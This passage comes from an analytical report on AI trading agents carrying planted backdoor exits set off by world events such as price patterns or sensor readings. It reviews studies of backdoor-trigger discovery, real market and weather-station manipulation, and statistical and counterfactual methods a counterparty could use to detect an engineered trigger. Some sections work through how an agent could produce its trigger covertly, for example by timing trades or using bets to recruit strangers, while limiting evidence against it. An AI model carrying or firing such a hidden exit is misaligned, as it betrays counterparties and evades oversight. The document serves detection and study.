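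They then rewarded the models for good guesses. A separate program attached each guess to ten requests, gave these to a fixed copy of the backdoored model, and measured how often the planted behaviour followed. After this training, the models scored between 0.54 and 1.00 on five backdoors. In four of the five cases, the reward rose suddenly. The remaining model, which had a backdoor for writing insecure code, also produced phrases that had the same effect although nobody had planted them.

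The training let the models find their triggers by trial and error, so these scores don't show that the models already knew them. The researchers also had to know the planted behaviour to run this training, but A's owner knows it too and could let an agent test guesses in the same way on a copy of the frozen policy. This would work best for short triggers, since an agent is very unlikely to guess a long random pattern and gets no reward until it does.

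Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of additional weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. Without this adapter, models of three sizes described their planted behaviour correctly less than 10 percent of the time. With it, the rate ranged from 37.7 percent for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 77.3 percent for the largest, with 14 billion. In a separate test on 56 larger models that their makers had trained to conceal a behaviour, 50 described it correctly at least once with the adapter. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar adapter that can reveal behaviours hidden behind a trigger phrase.

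A model may still report what it does but not when it does it. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that answered harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of the nine revealed that they would answer such requests, but none mentioned the cipher. According to the researchers, this is because the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages during training, never in text the models learned to write.

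If an agent knows that it may stop delivering but doesn't know what makes it stop, it cannot bring that condition about on purpose. A world trigger may be especially hard for a policy to name, because it too appears only in what the policy observes. The policy could still learn to act as if it knew the trigger, just as the learners in the prisoner's dilemma learned to act as if they knew the benefit of cooperating.

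### The missing experiment

Researchers have shown each of the four steps in some form, but no published experiment appears to combine all four in one agent. The backdoored shopping and note-keeping agents produce part of their own triggers, but only by taking actions their makers planted or through software that records what they do. The learners in the prisoner's dilemma acted for their own later benefit, but had no backdoor to set off. Shen and colleagues perhaps come closest, since their models learned to name a trigger and the planted behaviour then followed. But a separate program put the trigger into the model's input, and the trigger was only text.

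A direct test would not be very difficult to build. Researchers could plant an exit with a world trigger in a trading agent, put the agent in a simulated market where leaving the contract pays, and measure how often its trades produce the pattern that triggers the exit. They would then compare that rate with the rate for an agent that had the same training and incentives but no exit. If the agent with the exit produced the pattern more often, this would show that it acts as if it knew its trigger, but not that it intended to activate it.

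The lack of such a result should not reassure B much, because A's owner can have a separate program do the trading. It is still uncertain whether that program can move a real market in the right way.

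## Can market events be engineered, and what traces does that leave?

Prices are convenient world triggers because they are public and numerical, and anyone can move them a little by buying or selling. To set off the behaviour, whoever trades for A has to move a real price to the required level at the required time.

No published study seems to cover a trader who moves a price to set off a hidden behaviour. The evidence comes from traders who hold a contract that pays when a price meets some condition, and who gain by moving the price to meet it. This is a close analogy because in both cases a small price change decides something worth far more than the change itself. But these traders usually need the price to be on the right side of one level at one moment, whereas A needs a pattern that takes four days.

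### Bets on the next five minutes

On 12 February 2026, the betting platform Polymarket launched five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin. Each contract pays one dollar if the price at the end is at least as high as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new one starts every five minutes, day and night. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examined the first eight weeks.

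The official price came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A push on the largest exchange, Binance, can still move the combined price, because traders who profit from price gaps keep prices on the exchanges close together. In the median five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. A manipulator can tip the price in the last few seconds without outweighing all of that trading.

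The researchers measured net order flow, the difference between what eager buyers bought and what eager sellers sold. Compared with the months before Polymarket offered five-minute Bitcoin contracts, net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50 percent relative to the rest of the period. In about 6 percent of periods, the bet was still near even ten seconds before the end, with the "up" side costing between 40 and 60 cents. The increase in these periods was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. A general change in Bitcoin trading would not explain why the increase was largest when pushing the price could decide the bet.

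To find the periods most likely to contain a push, Dai and colleagues compared the last ten seconds with the first 250. If $F_i$ is the net order flow in the $i$-th ten-second interval, the score is

$$
\text{push intensity} = \frac{|F_{30}|}{\text{median}\,(|F_1|, \dots, |F_{25}|)}
$$

The top tenth of periods, 1,613 in all, were treated as manipulated. Net order flow in their last ten seconds averaged $1.7 million, compared with $68,000 in the rest. The suspect periods were otherwise quiet, and 44 percent of them fell on weekends, compared with 27 percent of normal periods. The same amount of money moves the price further when trading is quiet.

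The score uses neither the price of the bet nor its result, so the researchers could check whether the pushes worked. The table shows how often the less likely side won when a strong push favoured it.

| Favourite's price ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins, with a strong push | Underdog wins, normal periods |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% | 18% |
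| 80–90 cents | 54% | 9% |
| 90–100 cents | 34% | 1% |

A push overturned about a third of the bets that traders had considered almost certain. Anyone who knew the push was coming had a very good bet, because they could buy the underdog for less than ten cents and win a third of the time.

The results also give a rough check on the earlier assumption that A could move a price in the right direction three days out of four. The side the push supported won about 71 percent of the nearly even bets, counting pushes both for and against the favourite. At that rate, four pushes in a row would succeed about a quarter of the time. But A's pattern also requires four price changes of nearly the same size, which is harder than getting the direction right.

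### Late news, hedging or manipulation?

Part of these price moves disappeared within ten seconds of the end of the period. This suggests that the bursts of buying did not come from traders who had just received news, since news should change the price for good. The price reversed about a quarter of the final move in the nearly even periods and about a tenth in the others. There was no such reversal before the launch. Dealers on Binance also offered to trade about 19 percent more near the current price at the end of the nearly even periods, when they would normally offer less if they feared that the other side knew something.

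The reversal is only partial, though. Three quarters of the average move still remained in the nearly even periods, so some of the late trading may well have reflected real information. Some of the bets in the table could therefore have been overturned by a last-minute change in the news.

Hedging is another innocent explanation for the Bitcoin trades. A dealer that has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can protect itself by buying Bitcoin. Dai and colleagues reject this explanation partly because a nearly decided contract hardly responds to small price changes, so the dealer has almost nothing to hedge. Yet a push changed the result of these contracts a third of the time. The timing also doesn't fit hedging, because the dealers' exposure grew steadily over the five minutes while the Bitcoin trades came in one burst.

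The amounts make hedging an even less plausible explanation. Before an upward push, the dealers together were short about 1,350 "up" contracts and could lose at most about $1,400 on them. Hedging a loss that small would not require $1.7 million of Bitcoin.

### The winners

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate the profit of every wallet, or account. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five suspect periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met both conditions. Those wallets gained $8.2 million in the suspect periods and roughly broke even in the other periods. Market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million in the suspect periods, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

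Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they identified these wallets by profit and did not observe anyone's intent. Some of the owners may have been lucky or well informed. The wallets broke even in the other periods, but this doesn't rule out luck, because lucky traders chosen the same way would also show large gains only in the periods used to choose them. The blockchain doesn't show who traded on Binance, so the researchers cannot match a particular winner with a particular push.

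A would be harder to find by this method. It would gain by no longer having to make deliveries, so there would be no winning bet on a public record. But B would know exactly who had gained.

### Why a manipulator holds back

The researchers also built a model of the two markets. A manipulator buys an "up" contract, waits for an ordinary Bitcoin trade, and may then buy Bitcoin just before the end. If the ordinary trade was a purchase, the price has already gone her way and she does nothing. If it was a sale, she has to decide whether a push is worth the cost. Suppose that her purchase would raise the price from $x_0$ to $x_1$, and that $H(x)$ is the probability that the contract pays its one dollar at a closing price of $x$. A push is profitable if

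$$
H(x_1) - H(x_0) > x_1 - x_0
$$

The left side is the increase in the expected value of her contract, and the right side is the amount she overpays for the Bitcoin.

How far the price rises depends on the dealer who sells to her. The dealer can't tell whether a late buyer has information about Bitcoin or is just trying to win a bet. The more often manipulators act, the less likely a late purchase is to reflect real information, so the dealer raises the price less. Each attempt to push up the price then costs less but is also less likely to win the bet, and in the model the lower chance of winning outweighs the saving.

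She therefore chooses how often to enter, $q$, to maximise $q$ times her profit per entry. With the paper's illustrative values, the best $q$ is about 4 percent. This hurts ordinary bettors even when they never trade with her. Dealers respond less to late purchases, so genuine ones raise the price less, and in the same example an ordinary buyer's chance of winning falls from 50 to 47 percent.

The model assumes that dealers learn how often the manipulator acts, which is reasonable when a new contract starts every five minutes. By contrast, A needs its exit to fire only once. Dealers in the commodity market don't know about the contract or the exit and have no earlier pushes to learn from, so they would probably treat A's trades like anyone else's. This advantage would shrink with repeated attempts.

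### Longer periods and averaged prices

A push matters only if the result is still close. In the model, a close result becomes less likely as more people trade before the end, because traders with real information gradually move the price away from its starting level. When the number of earlier trades is even, a push is worthwhile only if purchases and sales balance exactly. With the same illustrative values, the chance of an exact balance is 45.5 percent after two trades and about 7 percent after twenty.

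Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract is a natural comparison because it used the same official price and had started four months earlier. Before the five-minute contract existed, the fifteen-minute one raised net order flow in the last ten seconds by only about 7 percent. It had no detectable effect on the size of price moves and caused no reversal. Dai and colleagues conclude that a longer period removes most of the manipulation.

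Some of their later figures fit this less well. They looked at moments after the five-minute contract had started when both contracts ended together. When only the fifteen-minute contract had nearly even odds, the late jump in order flow was about three times as large as when neither did, and more of the price move reversed. There were only 132 such cases, but they suggest that fifteen minutes may not have been long enough to stop traders who had become used to pushing the price.

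The other comparison came on 14 August 2026, when Polymarket's five-minute contract began using 60-second averages for the starting and final prices instead of the price at a single instant. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the final price only a sixth as much as before.

The researchers compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days after it. The extra order flow in nearly even periods disappeared after the change. Strong pushes had overturned 27 percent of the bets where the favourite cost at least 90 cents, but this fell to 2.5 percent, close to the 2.0 percent in normal periods. The researchers found little sign that manipulators had started to spread their trades over the whole minute.

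They also applied their profit test to the 79 days before the change, then followed the 921 wallets it picked out. The wallets' profit in suspect periods fell from $7.4 million to $8,000. Part of this fall would have happened anyway, because any group chosen for its past winnings tends to do worse later. Only 323 of the wallets were still trading, and press coverage of a first version of the study in July could have scared some manipulators off. The change in how often pushes succeeded is better evidence that averaging worked, since it doesn't depend on who was trading.

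A trigger based on daily closing prices is therefore much easier for A to produce than one based on daily averages. Ten seconds is 1/2,880 of an eight-hour trading day, so a late push that changes the close would hardly affect the average. To move the average, A would have to distort the price for hours, which would cost more and leave far more trades for an investigator to find. But A's owner chooses the trigger, and would presumably base it on closing prices.

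### Contracts that end when a price touches a barrier

The issuer of a *turbo certificate* is in a position more like A's than a Polymarket bettor is, because the issuer can be released from an obligation to its own customers, while the bettor wants to win money from strangers. Turbo certificates, which are popular in German-speaking countries, give buyers a magnified share of a stock's gains. If the stock falls to a fixed barrier, the certificate becomes worthless and the issuer owes nothing more. In 2009, investors in Vienna accused issuers of selling the stocks to push their prices down to the barrier.

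Corluka and Fischer (2012), in *Forensic Finance*, investigated the 12 stocks that these investors had named, using about 3,760 certificates that had hit their barriers between 2007 and 2010. They estimated a normal range for each day's price from the previous 15 days. A price at or below the bottom of this range set off an alarm. For the betting company Bwin, 79 days had both an alarm and at least one worthless certificate, compared with the 19 expected if the two were unrelated.

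But alarms and certificate losses would be related even if every issuer were honest, because a sharp fall in a stock both sets off an alarm and hits barriers. Corluka and Fischer then labelled eight of the stocks as manipulated, using a test of whether alarms accompanied the loss of certificates at least as often as for the other stocks. The label means little, because a stock received it unless its rate was significantly below that of the others, and two of the eight were slightly below the average.

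Their study of prices within the day is more informative. They followed each stock for three hours before and after it hit the lowest barrier of the day. On days with an alarm, Bwin's price returned on average to about where it had been three hours before the hit, and the order that hit the barrier was typically small. The average recovery was 4.75 percent on days with an alarm and 2.52 percent on other days. This is the same trace as on Binance, a brief push that reverses once the contract has ended. But the measure exaggerates the recovery because it uses the highest price in the following three hours, and even a price that moves at random will usually rise above its starting point at some time in that period.

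An issuer also has an honest reason to sell, because it often holds the stock to cover what it may owe on the certificates and no longer needs it once they are worthless. Such sales could push the price down further for a while after it hits the barrier. A, which trades to supply B, would have a similar excuse for its trades.

The data could not show who was responsible, because data protection rules hid the names of the buyers and sellers. Corluka and Fischer call their results a strong indication rather than evidence. On 22 January 2008, the same small order made Bwin certificates from three different issuers worthless in the same second, and the stock then rose by as much as 16 percent. All three issuers gained, so even if one of them had pushed the price on purpose, the gain alone could not show which one.

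Hong Kong has a similar product, the *callable bull/bear contract*, which the issuer must end early when the stock reaches a set price. This gives issuers a reason to push the stock to that price, as Lei, Ma and Yick (2020) point out in *Callable bull/bear contracts, call auction sessions, and price manipulations*. In May 2008, the Hong Kong exchange introduced a closing auction, in which it collected orders and then set one final price for each stock. It dropped the auction ten months later over concerns about manipulation. In July 2016, it brought back a version with price limits and a random finishing time, so that nobody could be sure of placing the last order.

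Early endings were significantly less likely under the new auction than under the old one, and unusual price moves around them were smaller. Lei and colleagues also found fewer early endings in the auction that opens each day, and they take these results as evidence that the new rules reduced manipulation. But the old auction ran during the financial crisis, when large price swings would have ended more contracts even without manipulation, so the number of early endings alone is weak evidence.

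### Warming up a thermometer

Bets on the weather depend on measurements, which people can control. Nobody can push the weather itself as they push a price, and this is part of its appeal for betting platforms. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, describes Kalshi's new markets as bets on something that people can hardly control.

Polymarket also takes bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. It previously settled them with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, which recorded sudden temperature jumps on 6 and 15 April 2026. According to DL News, one user turned $735 into nearly $14,000 by betting on the right temperature for the first date. Another user won $21,398 on the second date, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026). Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering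 After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the national weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint of tampering. French police opened an investigation. Michigan Public (2026) mentions a hair dryer, a lighter and a lucky coincidence as possible explanations.

The temperature reading is more suspicious than the winnings, which don't prove that the bettors tampered with anything. A meteorologist quoted by DL News says that one station recorded a jump in the early evening and no neighbouring station did. Real warm weather would have affected the others too. People also bet more than double the usual amount on the two days, which is a trace separate from the thermometer reading.

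If somebody did warm the sensor, it still worked correctly, because it reported the temperature of the air around it. A signed reading would be as genuine as a signed price. This gives a hidden exit many more possible triggers. A cannot cause a heatwave or an earthquake, but its policy never observes these directly. If the policy relies on one thermometer or one seismometer, A can produce the required reading with a hair dryer or a hammer. A would also have a better excuse than with a price, because the event would seem to be beyond anyone's control.

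Polymarket responded by switching to a station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, according to Moneywise, but the market still depends on a single thermometer. Using the median of several stations would help more, since somebody would have to warm most of them at the same time.

### Strangers who have a reason to help

A may not be able to move a price or a measurement alone, and an accomplice would have to know at least part of the pattern. A public betting market could solve this problem, because people can profit from causing an event they have bet on without knowing why anyone wants it to happen.

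Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, analyse a small version of this. Alice and Bob can each trade in a market on the result of a vote, and then they are the only two voters. The result $v$ is the average of their votes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Under one common rule, a trader who moves the market price from $p$ to $p'$ earns

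$$
(p - v)^2 - (p' - v)^2
$$

The market rewards a trader for moving the price closer to the result. The price starts at 0.5, and Alice trades first. Suppose she moves it to 0.75 and plans to vote yes. If Bob also votes yes, the result is 1, and he earns 0.0625 by moving the price from 0.75 to 1. If he votes no, the result is 0.5, and he earns the same amount by moving the price back to 0.5. If Alice moved the price above 0.75, Bob would earn more by voting no. She therefore stops at 0.75, where he is still willing to vote yes, and earns 0.1875 if he does.

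Alice and Bob never have to talk to each other, and Bob's vote no longer depends on what he knows or believes about the question. Alice chooses this approach if the probability that Bob will trade is above a threshold, which can be very low. In one example, where she thinks he is 75 percent likely to favour yes anyway, the threshold is less than 5 percent. Below the threshold, she does better by moving the price to her honest estimate of the result.

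A could use the same principle, although neither the model nor any experiment covers this case. Suppose A needs the commodity price to rise on a certain day, and a platform offers bets on whether it will. A could sell "up" contracts for less than they are worth. A large trader who bought enough of them would gain by pushing the price up, and A's losses on the bets would pay for the push. Anyone who checked A's bets afterwards would find that A had bet against the price rise that helped set off its hidden behaviour.

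False news could be another way to get strangers to trade. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that fabricated reports often changed the decisions of AI trading agents.

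## How could a counterparty tell an engineered trigger from a coincidence?

Whether A moves the price directly or gets strangers to do it, B sees an ordinary run of prices and then a missed delivery. A will call it bad luck, and sometimes that will be true. How well B can check that claim depends mainly on whether B knows the trigger.

### When B knows the trigger

Suppose B has found the exit in A's policy and knows the four-day price pattern that triggers it. One Monday the spot price jumps far above the contract price, so A loses money on every delivery. The pattern runs from Tuesday to Friday, and A stops delivering. Friday is the earliest day A could have completed the pattern after the jump.

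Let $H$ be the hypothesis that A traded that week to produce the pattern, and $E$ the completion of the pattern on Friday. Bayes' rule gives the odds of $H$ once B has seen $E$:

$$
\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}
$$

The first term on the right is the prior odds, which B would have given before seeing the pattern. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the pattern is if A worked to produce it than if nobody did.

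Suppose B's prior for $H$ is 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, and A succeeds half the time when it tries. If the trigger occurred by chance on 2 percent of days, the likelihood ratio would be 0.5/0.02, or 25. The odds would become 25 to 19, a probability of about 57 percent. But the pattern in the running example occurs by chance on only 0.01 percent of days, so the likelihood ratio is 5,000 and the probability that A engineered its exit is above 99 percent.

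In the example, the chance that luck explains the event is 43 percent, even though the event had only a 2 percent chance of happening by luck. B would be ignoring the prior if B took 2 percent as the chance that luck explains the event. This mistake is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society on doctors and nurses suspected of killing patients, warns against it. Very few medical staff are murderers, so the prior probability of murder is low, and chance may be the better explanation even when a cluster of deaths is a million times more probable under murder than under chance.

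B starts from a stronger position than a hospital does, because a policy with a hidden exit is suspicious in itself. If B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A would use the exit at the first opportunity, even the 2 percent event raises the probability to 96 percent. But B should not adopt that prior immediately, since whoever supplied the training data could have planted the exit without A's knowledge.

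### What cover costs A

A can weaken this evidence by choosing a more common trigger, but the exit will then fire more often when A doesn't want it to. The table uses the same 5 percent prior and 50 percent success rate.

| Chance of the trigger on an ordinary day | Probability that A engineered it | Chance of an accidental exit in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 10% |
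| 0.5% | 84% | 39% |
| 1% | 72% | 63% |
| 2% | 57% | 87% |

A would need a trigger that occurs on about 2.6 percent of days to make a coincidence look at least as likely as an engineered trigger. That trigger has a 93 percent chance of going off by accident within 100 days. If B wants to be 95 percent sure before it accuses anyone, A can use a much rarer trigger, one that occurs on 0.14 percent of days and has a 13 percent chance of going off by accident over the same period.

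Hiding the timing is an easier way for A to disguise an engineered trigger. B knew to look at Friday only because of Monday's jump. Suppose the spot price is above the contract price throughout, so that A could have made its attempt in any week. B must then consider how likely the pattern was to appear at any time in the 100 days. A has a seven in eight chance of succeeding in three attempts, while the chance of the pattern appearing by luck in that period is 1 percent. The probability that A engineered its exit falls from more than 99 percent to 82 percent.

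If $a$ is the chance of an accidental exit over the whole contract, the likelihood ratio here is at most $1/a$, because no probability can exceed 1. With a 5 percent prior, A can keep B's estimate at or below one half by accepting an accident risk of 1 in 19, or about 5 percent. When B knew which day to watch, A had to accept a risk of 93 percent to do the same. If A expects an investigation, it should therefore wait a while after a price jump before it trades for the pattern, and accept some deliveries at a loss.

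### When B knows only that A stopped

Most counterparties would be in a worse position, because they would not know the trigger. B would have to go through its records of the day A stopped and look for something unusual in the prices, the news, the weather or other firms' orders. Suppose it checks 10,000 independent candidates, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any given day. The chance that at least one of them occurred by luck is

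$$
1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63
$$

B may find, for example, that copper and wheat prices closed with the same last four digits. The odds against this were 10,000 to 1, but it is almost no evidence that the match was engineered, since a search of this size will usually turn up something just as strange.

B can also widen the search without noticing. If B accepts anything that happened in the week before A stopped, it has 70,000 chances of a match instead of 10,000, and a coincidental match is practically certain. If it accepts pairs of facts, 10,000 facts give it about 50 million pairs. It may also count near misses, such as two prices that agree in three digits out of four.

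MathWorld's *Coincidence*, following Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller, defines a coincidence as a surprising combination of events that seem related but have no apparent causal connection. Singal's *Coincidences* (2004) summarises their argument that people notice coincidences far more than they should because they remember notable events and forget ordinary ones. Diaconis and Mosteller also describe a "law of truly large numbers", under which very unlikely events become common given enough opportunities. When a Bulgarian lottery drew the same numbers two weeks running, a minister ordered an investigation, but Scientific American's *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery* attributes the repetition to chance, since many lotteries around the world have held draws for many years.

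Green and colleagues give the example of 1,000 events falling at random over a year. The chance that eight or more fall on one particular day is below 1 percent, but the chance that this happens on at least one day of the year is over 93 percent. An investigator who picks out the busiest day and then calculates how unlikely it was will therefore nearly always find that it seems too unlikely to be a coincidence.

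B can correct for the search by demanding a rarer event. If B searches 10,000 candidates, the event must have a chance of about 1 in 200,000 to keep the risk of a lucky match at 5 percent. But B needs to count every candidate it would have accepted, including those it never wrote down, and it will probably underestimate the number. A safer method is to treat any match as a guess and test it on something that played no part in the search, such as the policy itself or a later exit.

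### Explanations that B may overlook

Even if B can rule out luck, A may not be responsible. Green and colleagues describe a cluster of deaths on a ward for newborn babies in Toronto, where suspicion fell on a nurse. Investigators learned only later that new latex products in the feeding equipment could have caused the deaths. On an English ward, a similar rise in deaths began when the supplier of milk formula changed.

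A's policy might have stopped because of a software fault, or because it had never learned to handle such a large price jump. The price pattern might come from a trader pushing the price to win a bet. An outsider might have planted the exit in A's policy and set it off to harm A or B. Each of these could produce an event that would be very unlikely by chance alone.

Investigators also tend to find more evidence against someone they already suspect. Green and colleagues give an invented example of a hospital where the death rate doubles after a new nurse arrives, for reasons unrelated to her. A fair review classes a tenth of the deaths as suspicious, which gives 10 before her arrival and 20 after it. But if knowing when she was there leads reviewers to call only 5 percent of the earlier deaths suspicious and 15 percent of the later ones, they count 5 before and 30 after, and the risk seems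 to have risen sixfold instead of twofold.

Their remedy is blinding, which means the experts who judge the evidence don't know which answer would incriminate the suspect. B could give an outside analyst A's trades from 50 weeks, without saying which week A stopped delivering, and ask which trades have no obvious business purpose. If the analyst picks the right week, that is much better evidence than the opinion of someone who already knew where to look.

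### Finding the trigger by replaying the day

If B can run the frozen policy on the recorded states from the day deliveries stopped, it may not need statistics to find the trigger. B first checks that the policy stops delivering again. Then it changes one feature at a time, for example by raising Thursday's closing price slightly, and sees whether the policy keeps delivering. With 1,000 recorded features this takes 1,000 runs, which a computer can do quickly.

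B can also use this method to test A's explanations. If A says that its policy stopped because prices were unusually volatile, B can run the policy on the same price moves in a different order. It should stop again if volatility was the cause, but keep running if it has the planted exit.

Changing one feature at a time can mislead B if the trigger tolerates errors. An exit that accepts a 40-bit key with up to four wrong bits will still fire after any single change to a perfect key, and B would wrongly conclude that none of the 40 features mattered. B therefore has to change groups of features as well. If the policy has a memory, B also needs to replay the whole history leading up to the day. Some altered states will be so unnatural that the policy reacts to their strangeness, so B should vary features within their normal range.

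A successful replay shows what the policy responded to, which the search through the records could not, but it cannot show who produced the pattern.

### Connecting A with the event

B next needs to look for a causal path from something A did to the trigger. If there is none, A didn't engineer the event, although it may still have planted the exit and hoped the trigger would occur by chance. B should check whether A influenced the sensors as well as the event itself.

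Finding a path proves only that A had the opportunity. In 1988, an American judge acquitted the nurse Jane Bolding of murdering patients in intensive care. She had been the main nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while the number during comparable periods with other nurses had never exceeded five. Green and colleagues report that an epidemiologist told the court the odds of this happening by chance were one in 100 trillion. The judge held that the evidence placed her at the scene but did not connect her with a criminal act. A is likewise always present, because it trades in the market every day.

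Beyond checking whether A had the opportunity to create the pattern, B can test whether A's trades were pivotal by removing them from the record and estimating whether the pattern would still have appeared. The result is only an estimate because other traders would have behaved differently in A's absence. The test can also miss an engineered trigger. If A and an accomplice each bought enough to complete a price rise, removing either one's purchases leaves the rise in place, so neither seems pivotal. It can also mistake a coincidence for an engineered trigger, because a large trader's ordinary purchases often decide whether the price closes up or down. B should therefore check how often A's trades were pivotal in earlier months, when A had nothing to gain from the pattern.

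Timing can make an innocent explanation less likely. A purchase just before the close, like the late bursts of Bitcoin trading on Binance, is suspicious if A normally buys in the morning. A change in A's habits soon after the spot price jumped is also informative. But a jump gives any buyer a reason to change its plans, so B should compare A with other firms that had to buy the same commodity that week.

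Another sign is a loss that A had no other reason to take. Suppose A sells 1,000 units on Thursday at 98 and buys them back on Friday at 100. It has lost 2,000 and has the same stock as before. If A can't explain this by a cancelled order or a need for cash, the most natural explanation is that it wanted to move the price. Finding no such loss is much weaker evidence of innocence, because A could use its own stock levels or slightly late deliveries as the trigger and lose almost nothing.

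### Do exits cluster when A gains?

If A has many contracts, B may be able to compare the times when exits fired with the times when A benefited. Rosenthal (2013), in *Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal*, shows how powerful this can be. People who worked in shops that sold lottery tickets had won about 200 of the 5,713 major prizes in Ontario between 1999 and 2006. To find out how many they should have won, Rosenthal took an estimate of 60,000 sellers, each of whom spent 1.5 times as much on tickets as the average adult, in a population of 8.9 million adults:

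$$
5{,}713 \times \frac{60{,}000 \times 1.5}{8{,}900{,}000} \approx 57
$$

The chance of 200 or more wins when the expected number is 57 is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion trillion. The number of sellers and their spending were uncertain, so Rosenthal repeated the calculation with the lottery company's largest estimates. The expected number rose to 123, but the chance of 200 wins was still less than one in seven billion. The result showed that many sellers were cheating their customers, but it didn't identify which of the 200 winners had cheated.

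Suppose the spot price is well above A's contract price on 20 percent of days. If ten separate exits occur at times unrelated to A's interests, about two should fall on those days. The chance that eight or more do is about 1 in 13,000.

That calculation assumes that the pattern is equally common on all days. Prices may well move more when they are high, so the pattern would also occur more often by itself on the days when A gains. Green and colleagues give a hospital example of the same problem. A nurse seems to be linked to suspicious deaths, and the probability that chance would produce so strong a link is only 1.7 percent. But she mostly works mornings, when more patients die whoever is on duty. Correcting for this raises the probability to 38 percent. B should therefore compare A's exits with the natural firing rate on days of high prices, not on all days.

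The exits must also be separate events. If forty contracts use the same policy and the trigger is a public price, one price pattern ends all forty on the same day, and B learns no more than it would from a single exit. A trigger based on the position of a robot arm would give B more separate events to count, because each missed order needs its own trigger.

### Adding up the evidence

B can multiply the likelihood ratios for different pieces of evidence if the pieces are independent of each other both when A is guilty and when A is innocent. If a late trade is five times as likely when A is guilty, and an unexplained loss is four times as likely, together they multiply the odds of guilt by 20. But if A lost money because it traded late, when prices were poor, multiplying the ratios would count some of the same evidence twice.

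P-values can't be combined by multiplying them. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. In 2003, a Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murdering patients after hearing that the chance of so many deaths during her shifts was 1 in 342 million. A witness had calculated this figure by multiplying three p-values, one for each hospital where she had worked. Multiplication makes the result smaller even when nothing is wrong. A nurse with an ordinary record and a p-value of 0.5 at each of ten hospitals would have a product of about 1 in 1,000. Green and colleagues report that the true chance for de Berk may have been as high as 1 in 25, and another court acquitted her in 2010.

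Statistics worked better in the case of Harold Shipman, an English doctor convicted of 15 murders in 2000. Other doctors noticed that unusually many of his patients were dying, but a first police investigation found too little evidence to charge him. The police later found altered wills and falsified medical records. For B, similar evidence might be a message in which A's trading desk discusses the pattern, or a record of A testing the exit before the contract began. If B has full access to A's files and finds nothing like this, that is some evidence that A is innocent.

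### Did A intend it?

This evidence concerns what A did and how likely the result was. An engineered trigger also requires a purpose, and if the trader is a program, B can't ask it what it wanted. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action guaranteed the outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

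More formally, let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows, $\hat\pi$ an alternative it could have followed, and $U$ the agent's utility, a measure of how good a result is for it. The agent intended the outcomes $Y$ if

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y \leftarrow Y_{\pi}}\big]
$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The right side is what the agent would expect from the alternative if $Y$ still turned out as it does under $\pi$. Both sides use the agent's own beliefs about what causes what.

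On the last day of the price pattern, the price has to rise and A buys. Suppose leaving the contract is worth 100 to A, stock for its other customers is worth 30 after A has paid for it, and stock it doesn't need costs it 10.

| A's situation | Value of buying | Value of not buying if the rise is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the exit, needs no stock | 90 | 100 |
| Needs stock, knows nothing of the exit | 30 | 0 |
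| Needs stock and wants the exit | 130 | 100 |

When A needs no stock, it would be better off not buying if the price were certain to rise anyway, so it intended the rise. When A needs stock and doesn't know about the exit, it would still want to buy even if the price were certain to rise anyway, so it did not intend the rise.

If A needs the stock and also wants the exit, guaranteeing the rise alone would still leave A with a reason to buy, because it would otherwise miss the stock. If both the stock and the rise were guaranteed, not buying would also be worth 130. Ward and colleagues' definition allows for several reasons at once, so under it A intended both the stock and the rise, even though A would have made the same purchase without the exit. An honest business reason therefore doesn't rule out intent to cause the rise under this test, if A knew about the exit and wanted it.

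The definition is more lenient on A in another way. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision actually causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. If A buys to complete the pattern but the price would have risen anyway, A did not intentionally cause the rise, though B would probably think just as badly of A for trying.

Since beliefs matter, A could also divide the knowledge among its staff. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to run him over. Similarly, a trader at A who has orders to push up the price, but has never heard of the exit, intends to raise the price but not to cause the release. B would have to apply the test to whoever gave the orders.

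### Testing intention from behaviour

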